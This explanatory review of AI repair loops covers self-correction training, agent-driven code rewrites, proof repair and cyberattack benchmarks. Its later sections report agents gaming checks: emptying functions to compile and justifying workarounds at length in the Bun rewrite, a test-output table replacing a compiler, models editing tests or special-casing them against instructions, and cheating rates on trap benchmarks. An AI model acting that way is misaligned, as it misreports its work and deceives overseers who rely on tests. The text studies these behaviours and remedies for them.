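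The skill transferred unevenly to easier problems. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the 70B model's score in the loop rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. Its score with independent attempts rose by the same 5.4 points, so the advantage of the loop did not change. After training, the 8B model gained from the loop on HumanEval+, whereas before it had done better with independent attempts. Training also helped less when the sampling budget was large. With 100 samples per CodeContests problem and ten final submissions, it raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%, possibly because reinforcement learning had made the model's outputs less varied.

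*ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to review and correct its code without running it. The trained model used about 40% fewer tokens than the original model when both could revise their code, and it almost always reviewed its work exactly once. The paper calls this pattern disciplined, but it also means the number of reviews hardly depends on whether a program needs one.

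Chen and colleagues report in their survey of self-improvement research that nearly all new systems for refining outputs base their criticism on an outside signal such as execution or retrieval, and that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare. Researchers have applied similar training to agents that use software tools. Bozoğlan and colleagues describe one project that used reinforcement learning on simulated error diagnoses to stop small models from repeating invalid tool calls, and another that trained models on transcripts with deliberately inserted failures.

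### Checking and backtracking inside one response

Reasoning models, which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made prominent, learned to do something similar to a repair loop within a single response. During training, a model writes a long chain of reasoning and earns a reward if an automatic check accepts the final answer, so nobody has to mark the useful steps. If the model doubts a step, tries another route and reaches the right answer, training makes the whole response more likely, including the doubt and the change of direction. Developers can then train smaller models to imitate these responses.

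Such a response is a single generation, but within it the model may propose an answer, criticise it and replace it, much as Self-Refine does over several calls. This behaviour is called "reflection", but a model that reflects does not necessarily correct its errors. As the previous section described, Kang and colleagues found that reflection after a first answer rarely corrected a wrong one.

They ran training experiments to find out why models still improve when they learn from responses full of reflection. They made six training sets from correct responses to mathematics problems, cutting the responses off after the first appearance of an answer in one set, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest responses scored 4.05 points higher on average than those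 trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflection for only 0.3.

Training on examples of successful correction did not help either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training responses in which the model fixed a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. The trained Llama model followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time at one extreme and 5.3% at the other, and Qwen did so 4.1% and 3.6% of the time. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy in two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflection added only 0.3 and 0.1 points more.

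These figures again exclude any mistakes the models corrected before reaching a first answer, so better checking could partly explain the better first answers. Reflection after the first answer still helps somewhat. Stopping Qwen3 8B at the first detected answer reduced token use by 29.9%, but also lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can in principle find any error in its solution by reflection. When a model reflects on software, it can only guess at facts that running the program would reveal, such as whether it exceeds a time limit.

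*NEXT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of execution data in training. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2-L faulty Python programs with comments showing how each variable changed as the program ran. For each problem it rarely solved, the model wrote 32 explanations and fixes. The researchers kept those whose fixes passed the tests, trained the model on them and repeated the process up to ten times. The share of programs the model fixed on its first try rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. A version trained and tested without the execution records reached 44.1%, so the records added about five points, but most of the improvement did not depend on them.

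### Better diagnosis or better programming

Ni and colleagues also judged the model's explanations of bugs separately from its fixes, which few experiments do. Human raters compared explanations from before and after training for 104 faulty programs. The number they rated completely correct rose from 27 to 48, and the number they rated incorrect fell from 53 to 32.

As a second test, the researchers gave the explanations to smaller models and asked them to fix the programs. A good diagnosis should help even a model that is weaker at programming. The smaller models' average success rate rose from 22.5% to 28.8%, a much smaller gain than the trained model made with its own fixes.

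Most of that model's improvement does not seem to come from writing better diagnoses. A version trained to produce fixes without explanations was about as likely to succeed on its first try. On a separate set of faulty HumanEval programs, it fixed 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for the version that wrote explanations. The explanations led to more varied fixes, which helped when the model could try several times. The version without explanations may also have learned to locate bugs without describing them.

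All these models started from the same faulty programs, so better first drafts cannot explain the gains. But this kind of test can overestimate how well a model repairs its own work. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on the same collection of faulty programs, which other models had written. Pair-SFT raised its success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost matching SCoRe's 60.6%. Yet when the Pair-SFT model revised its own HumanEval programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

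## Software and mathematics finished through long repair loops

Most of the programs in these experiments would fit on one screen. Real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than a model can write in one response or read at once. A project of that size takes thousands of calls to a model, and something has to check the pieces along the way. In 2026 engineers finished two such projects with agents and published accounts of them. The accounts show how a repair loop operates at full scale, although the projects were not controlled experiments.

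### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers must release memory themselves. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and doing it twice can crash the program. Bun had many such bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of them before the program runs.

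*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was writing about an employer's product.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the loop on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were writing 1,300 lines a minute, though none of this code worked yet.

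The repairs then went through a series of checks:

| Stage | Check | What the agents received after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Two reviewing agents | Suspected bugs |
| Compiling | Rust compiler, one code package at a time | Compiler errors, grouped by file |
| Starting up | Running each of Bun's commands | A record of where the program crashed |
| Local testing | About 100 randomly chosen test files at a time | The errors and crash records from each failing test |
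| Full testing | The whole test suite on six platforms | The tests that failed on each platform |

The compiling stage began with about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents. The software around the agents ran the compiler once for each package, saved the errors to a file and divided them among the agents. One agent fixed each batch, two reviewed the changes and another applied the final corrections. Checking parts separately saves the most work on long outputs, as the calculation for solutions made of parts predicts. A compiler makes separate checking possible because its errors identify the faulty file and line.

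The compiler could check that the pieces fitted together and that ordinary Rust code followed the language's memory rules. It could not fully check the roughly 4% of the new code inside "unsafe" blocks, where Rust allows operations that the compiler cannot verify. It also couldn't check whether the new Bun behaved like the old one, so the test suite was used for that. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they ran on both versions unchanged. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

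Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Every test passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on all six platforms by 14 May. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, a breakdown of the project's 6,755 commits (saved sets of changes), describes several repair campaigns running in parallel at this stage, including one for unreliable tests.

The reviewing agents caught some bugs that the compiler missed. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume that the change was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a connection to a library that would close it a moment later and then free its memory, which Rust would already have freed by then. The code compiled, but a reviewer found the bug. Sumner gives three such examples, but they don't show how many bugs the reviewers missed or how often they raised false alarms.

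### What the person did

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, minutes into the translation, agents began to undo each other's work with version control commands, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands.

A more serious problem appeared when the goal was to make every package compile. Some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

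Sumner also made the largest decisions, including to translate everything at once and to copy the old structure closely. Before merging the new version into the main project, Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side and confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The agents generated 690 million tokens, and the final change added about 1.01 million lines, or about 680 tokens per line. A line of code is typically about a dozen tokens, so only about 2% of what the agents wrote ended up in the finished program. The rest included reasoning, reviews and code that later rounds replaced.

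The new version passed every test but still had new bugs. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the rewrite and broke afterwards, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` removes that code from the released version, so one necessary step worked for developers but was missing for users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

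However, the Rust version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig release. Some of these fixes came after the merge, when the team also put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review. Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

### GitHub's slower route

GitHub similarly rewrote its Copilot runtime, which manages sessions, tools and model calls for its coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite was too expensive before agents. Agents wrote most of the new runtime's more than 800,000 lines of Rust.

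| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| How the new code arrived | One change of about a million lines | 128 pull requests |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |

According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub combined automated tests with human review and kept releasing new versions throughout the rewrite. Old and new parts could call each other, so the team replaced the runtime a piece at a time. Sumner had rejected that approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new code.

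GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the rewrite, but colleagues reviewed it and built the parts that let other programs use the runtime. Even so, no person read all 800,000 lines. The average pull request contained more than 6,000 lines of the final code, so the automated tests had to do much of the checking.

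GitHub was keeping a product in service while replacing it, and the two projects used different source languages and ways of working, so the difference in speed does not measure how well either loop worked.

### How a proof checker guides repair

A proof checker covers every case, not just a sample as tests do. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's own judgement at the bottom. They observe that systems have improved most where the signal is strongest.

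Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code, together with a program that checks them. A proof is often a list of commands, and Lean works out after each one what remains to prove. Suppose a model has to prove that reversing the order of three numbers does not change their sum:

```lean
theorem reorder (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
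  rw [Nat.add_comm c a]
```

The command `rw` replaces one side of a known equation with the other. The first line correctly changes a + b to b + a, which leaves b + a + c = c + b + a to prove. The second line tries to replace c + a, but that expression does not occur in the remaining equation. Lean rejects the line and returns its position, the pattern it could not find and the equation it searched. The model can now see that it should treat b + a as one block and move c in front of it:

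```lean
theorem reorder (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
  rw [Nat.add_comm (b + a) c, Nat.add_assoc]
```

The last rule, `Nat.add_assoc`, regroups the right-hand side so that the two sides match, and Lean accepts the proof. The error message was more informative than a failing software test usually is, because it showed both the faulty step and the exact state of the problem at that point. However, Lean only checks that a step is valid, so the model gets no warning when a valid step leads to a dead end.

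*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open theorem-proving model with 32 billion parameters and measured the effect of Lean's feedback on its performance. In standard mode, the model wrote 32 independent proofs for each problem. In repair mode, it also made 32 attempts, but could revise each failed proof up to twice using Lean's error messages.

| Test | Independent proofs | With repair |
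|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| PutnamBench, university competition problems | 43 solved | 57 solved |

Repair helped little on miniF2F, where few unsolved problems remained, but on PutnamBench it solved 14 more problems, an increase of a third. The comparison favours repair if the budget is counted in proofs, because an attempt with repair can include three. It is closer in tokens, since repair raised the limit on each attempt only from about 32,000 to 40,000. At those limits, 32 attempts with repair could use as many tokens as 40 without it, and eight extra attempts seem unlikely to solve 14 more problems. The budgets are still not quite matched, because actual token use may differ from the limits.

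### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. As Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, the proof shows that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

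If every agent ran the whole time, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent. The example shows what a large search with a reliable verifier can achieve, but it does not measure how much repair contributed. The agents could have reached the same proof by correcting a nearly complete draft or by abandoning thousands of drafts until one worked. The final check confirms that the proof is correct, but it does not show whether the errors the checker reported earlier guided the agents.

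The contribution of human ideas is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### How often agents finish long tasks

Famous successes do not show how often agents fail. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks that the company's own researchers handed to agents:

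| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Working without help, the agents failed at these tasks more often than they succeeded. Their success rate varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, and says that work that seemed complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

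Agents succeeded on the longer tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict. If the risk were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI measured 35%. The mixture of easy and hard tasks that Zhao described can produce the same pattern, so this result is not evidence that agents recover well from mistakes in long tasks.

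Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, for the company's earlier estimates, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks where the agent could not tell. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving those tasks out inflates the success rates. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks over the six months before that report.

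METR measures task length more systematically, because its researchers choose the tasks and time skilled people on them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's "time horizon". The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and an agent may take much more or less time. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That model is now long out of date, but the researchers' explanation for the trend is still relevant to repair. They attributed it mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt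 to mistakes.

Part of the evidence came from reading failed runs. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. Giving up too soon was more common with o1, accounting for 16 of its failures and 8 of GPT-4's. The samples are small, but they suggest that newer models make better use of the failures they see.

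### Errors that stay in the context

In a long loop, the agent's earlier mistakes also stay in the text it reads and can make new mistakes more likely, an effect that short benchmarks hardly show. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. In every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps badly.

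Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the text was the only cause, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, even though its length stayed the same. But for models that reasoned before each answer, accuracy late in the task hardly depended on how many errors the record contained.

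This helps explain the earlier findings that small models tend to repeat a failed tool call when they can see it in the prompt, and that several models did better when Adnan and Kuhn cleared the failed session and started again. It also suggests that Sumner had a good reason to give reviewers only the changed code, since they could not inherit mistaken reasoning they never saw. The effect disappeared in reasoning models on this simple task, so it may matter less for current agents, though adding numbers is a limited test of what happens over days of programming.

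### Why the cases cannot isolate the loop

The first translation in the Bun rewrite did not compile, and it would have stayed that way without some use of the compiler's errors and the failing tests. Feedback was necessary in that sense, but the account cannot establish how much of the success came from repair and how much from everything else that was new about the project.

A better model alone can make much longer work possible. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing

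H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps, a relationship that Sinha and colleagues use to explain why small gains in accuracy matter. At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times longer with no change to the loop at all.

Parallel work further complicates the comparison. At Bun, the 64 agents mostly divided the work, which shortened the calendar time. In a search for a proof, thousands of agents can also try different routes, and one may succeed without repairing anything, because more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, just as pass@k rises with k.

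It is just as hard to tell how much human help contributed to the results. Sumner noticed the empty placeholders and changed the rules before they could spread through the code. Without that correction, the loop might have produced a program that compiled but did very little. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they identified, while models helped carry the ideas out.

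The published cases are also a selected group, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. A company has good reason to describe a rewrite that worked, particularly if it sells the agent that did the work, and less reason to describe one it abandoned.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could give three groups of agents the same broken translation, the same model and the same number of tokens. One group would repair each failing file, another would translate it again from the original Zig, and a third would repair it without seeing the error messages. Running this on a project the size of Bun would be expensive, but a few hundred files would be enough to compare the methods at the compiling stage.

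## Cases where the loop passes the check and misses the goal

A repair loop stops when the verifier accepts an output, so it selects for whatever passes, including work that misses the goal. In the Bun rewrite, some agents made packages compile by emptying the functions that had errors. Feedback can make such false passes more likely.

Suppose a model has to write a function `is_leap(year)` for the modern calendar. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. The loop has three tests:

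```python
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

The first program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and it fails the third test. Here are three possible revisions:

```python
# Revision A
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0

# Revision B
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

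# Revision C
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

All three pass, so the loop returns whichever one the model writes first, but only C is correct. B is an attempt at the general rule, but it gives the wrong answer for 2000. A passes only because it treats 1900 as a special case, and it gives the wrong answer for 2100. The failure report named 1900, which made A easy to write.

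More tests help only if they include years the code gets wrong. Between 2001 and 2400, A is wrong for three years and B for one. A hundred tests on randomly chosen years from that period would miss A's error 47% of the time and B's 78% of the time. Someone who knows the leap-year rule could catch both errors with two tests, for 2000 and 2100.

The same selection happens with much larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could repeatedly run visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination.

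In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table and dropped the real compiler.

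Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor. Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", after the usual term for scoring well without doing the intended task. But combining features is harder than building each one, so a program also has a gap when the agent tried to do the intended task and didn't finish.

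### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates gaming from honest mistakes by giving agents coding problems whose tests contradict the written specification. The problems come from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues in open-source software projects. In the "one-off" version, one test is changed to expect a wrong value. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions.

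On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the pass rates were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. Rates were much lower on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special cases like revision A and objects that compared as equal to whatever the test expected.

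Agents could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failed tests after each submission. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the violation rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. Most violations therefore did not depend on extra submissions. But the agents could run commands, including the tests, before submitting, so even a single submission could follow many rounds of repair. The comparison probably understates the effect of the whole loop.

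These rates describe what models do when they cannot succeed honestly, so they don't show how often models game ordinary tests. Some violations may also be well meant. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that an agent may treat contradictory tests as a broken assignment, repair them and say so. In one such case from Zhong and colleagues, Sonnet 3.7 broke the instructions by reversing a faulty test, but left a comment explaining why.

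### Newer models

Phan and colleagues designed tasks that seem possible, make clear that the agent should do its own work, and contain a planted opportunity to cheat. They tested nine agents in September 2026. The overall score averages ten categories, including mathematics, writing and board games. In the software category, the agent must fix an issue in a project whose version history already contains the fix, and searching for that fix counts as cheating. The table shows eight of the nine agents.

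| Agent | Cheating score, all categories | Software tasks with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix on the software tasks but cheated on nearly every task in several other categories, so good behaviour in one kind of work does not guarantee it elsewhere. The software column also counts only looking up the fix as cheating, and an agent that never does this could still write special cases for the tests.

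The rates are lower on tasks not designed as traps. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It found them in 10 of 78 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 of 67 for Claude Opus 5, 1 of 67 for Claude Fable 5 and none of 68 for GPT-6 Astra. With only 68 cases, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 5%.

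Even a modest number of unearned passes can make a measurement unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that when METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the higher figure counts those runs as successes and that METR considered none of its figures robust.

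### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

A program can also pass its tests legitimately and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by agents for SWE-bench Verified, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

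The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Review is evidently inconsistent, so METR measured the agents against that 68%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing patches. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem.

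The newest model in this study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not respond to the maintainers' comments as a human contributor normally would. The result shows how little the tests covered, but it doesn't show whether agents could have satisfied the maintainers after another round or two.

Better tests can supply some of the missing coverage. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and rescored existing results. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and GPT-5.2 from 69.0% to 51.6%, so the new tests rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the solutions the old ones had accepted. Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a real project may require details of one particular change when other solutions would be equally valid.

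### Security lost over repeated revisions

Ordinary tests seldom check security, so a program can become less safe while still passing them. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that security tools and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times, each time working from the previous version. The researchers did this once for each of four kinds of request, producing 400 revised programs.

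The number of vulnerabilities per program averaged 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The totals depended heavily on the request:

| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code, with no details | 67 | 14 |
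| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

In one case, the model made a program faster by removing the checks that kept the program within its own memory. Even when asked to improve security, the model introduced new flaws, often by replacing standard encryption code with its own. Only 27% of the security rounds made a program safer overall, and most of those were among the first three rounds.

This experiment is weaker evidence about repair loops than the paper's title suggests. The researchers scanned every version for vulnerabilities but never showed the results to the model, and no verifier rejected versions that were worse than the one before. The setup was therefore closer to intrinsic self-correction. Every program started out secure, so revisions were more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them, as with the model in the two-state calculation that starts above its ceiling.

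The prompts also contributed to the increase in vulnerabilities. Half of them asked for new features or more speed, and new features add code that can contain flaws. Vulnerabilities rose with the complexity of the code. The study didn't test the model adding the same features in one step, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from repetition. It also used GPT-4o, which is long out of date.

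Newer models still write working code that is insecure. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real tasks that required fixing a vulnerability. The model's programs passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%. A loop that ran only the functional tests would therefore have accepted an insecure program on at least 40.8% of the tasks. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in such findings.

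### How well the remedies work

Hiding the tests is the most effective remedy in these experiments. When Zhong and colleagues did this, violations fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks because they lost useful feedback. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing special cases like revision A.

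A compromise is to show the agent some tests and keep others for the final decision. The hidden tests' results must stay out of the loop, because an agent that receives them repeatedly can fit its program to those tests too. Making the visible tests more demanding is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

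Independent review can catch what tests miss, but automated reviewers also make mistakes. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for violations in records of agents' work. The models caught 86–89% of violations on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent justified a wrong change as necessary for compatibility with older software, and the reviewing model accepted this explanation. Sumner's reviewers at Bun saw only the changed code, which may protect against such persuasion, but nobody has measured whether it does. Human reviewers understand a project better, but they are slow and, as the 68% approval rate shows, inconsistent.

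Stricter instructions work very well for some models and tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, similar changes lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Newer models show the same limits:

- According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on impossible coding problems, an instruction not to cheat lowered the rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.
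- *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs and gave them internet access. Its instructions explicitly banned cheating, yet reviewing models flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code.
- Phan and colleagues found that reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating, but one of them raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score.

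Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better on the SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting version, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the unaltered tasks fell only slightly, but a person has to answer the requests.

The evidence for limiting the number of rounds is weaker. Going back to one submission would have removed only about an eighth of the violations that Zhong and colleagues counted. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three rounds before a person reviews the code, but they inferred this limit from the growth in vulnerabilities and did not test it. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that five attempts or fewer were best, but this was for resampling with weak tests and a high penalty for wrong answers. The best direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tracked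 the gap between visible and hidden scores as agents kept working. Extra rounds did not close the gap, and in some settings it widened late in the run. Stopping earlier could have avoided that increase, but the gap already existed in the early rounds.

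## Laboratory tests of repair loops in cyberattack tasks

Exploit development is well suited to a repair loop because a working exploit is hard to write but easy to recognise. Many laboratory tests hide a *flag*, a random string that the agent has no permission to read. The software confirms a break-in by comparing the string the agent submits with the flag. Other tests use *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In these tests, the software checks whether the attacker ends up with more money than at the start.

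The agent can make many attempts with little risk that such checks will accept a failed attack. The goal is also narrow, since an exploit may need to work only once, against one target, whereas the `is_leap` function had to be right for every year.

A defender's patch is more like the leap-year function, because it has to stop every attack through the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both exploiting and patching smart-contract flaws that real attackers had exploited. The best score was 43.7% for exploits and 23.4% for patches. The two scores come from different checks, so the gap is only a rough guide to which task is harder.

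### Taking away the results of execution

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tests the loop most directly. Its system divides an attack among several agents that use the same model. One plans the next step, another runs it in an isolated environment, and a third interprets the result for the planner. The researchers ran the system on Gemini 2.5 Pro, removed one part at a time, and measured the effect.

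The tests used three benchmarks. CyBench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, BountyBench includes 40 exploit tasks based on real software, and in CyberGym the agent must write inputs that trigger known flaws.

| Version | CyBench | BountyBench, exploits | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| Without long-term memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 22.6% |
| Without code browsing | 47.5% | 42.5% | 27.9% |
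| Without execution feedback | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Single generation, no system | 13.6% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Removing execution feedback reduced performance by far the most. On BountyBench, the system then did no better than a single generation by the same model, so the planning, memory and security documents added almost nothing without execution results. This agrees with the coding experiments in which outside results helped more than a model's own judgement.

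An agent runs commands to learn what is on the target and to see whether its attack worked. Without execution it loses both kinds of information, so the drop does not measure the effect of repair alone.

The study did not compare the loop with fresh attempts either. Co-RedTeam took an average of 362 seconds per CyBench task, enough time for about seven single generations at 50 seconds each. If every task had the same 13.6% chance of success, seven independent attempts would solve 64% of them. The real figure would be lower because some tasks are much harder than others, but the published results cannot show how much lower.

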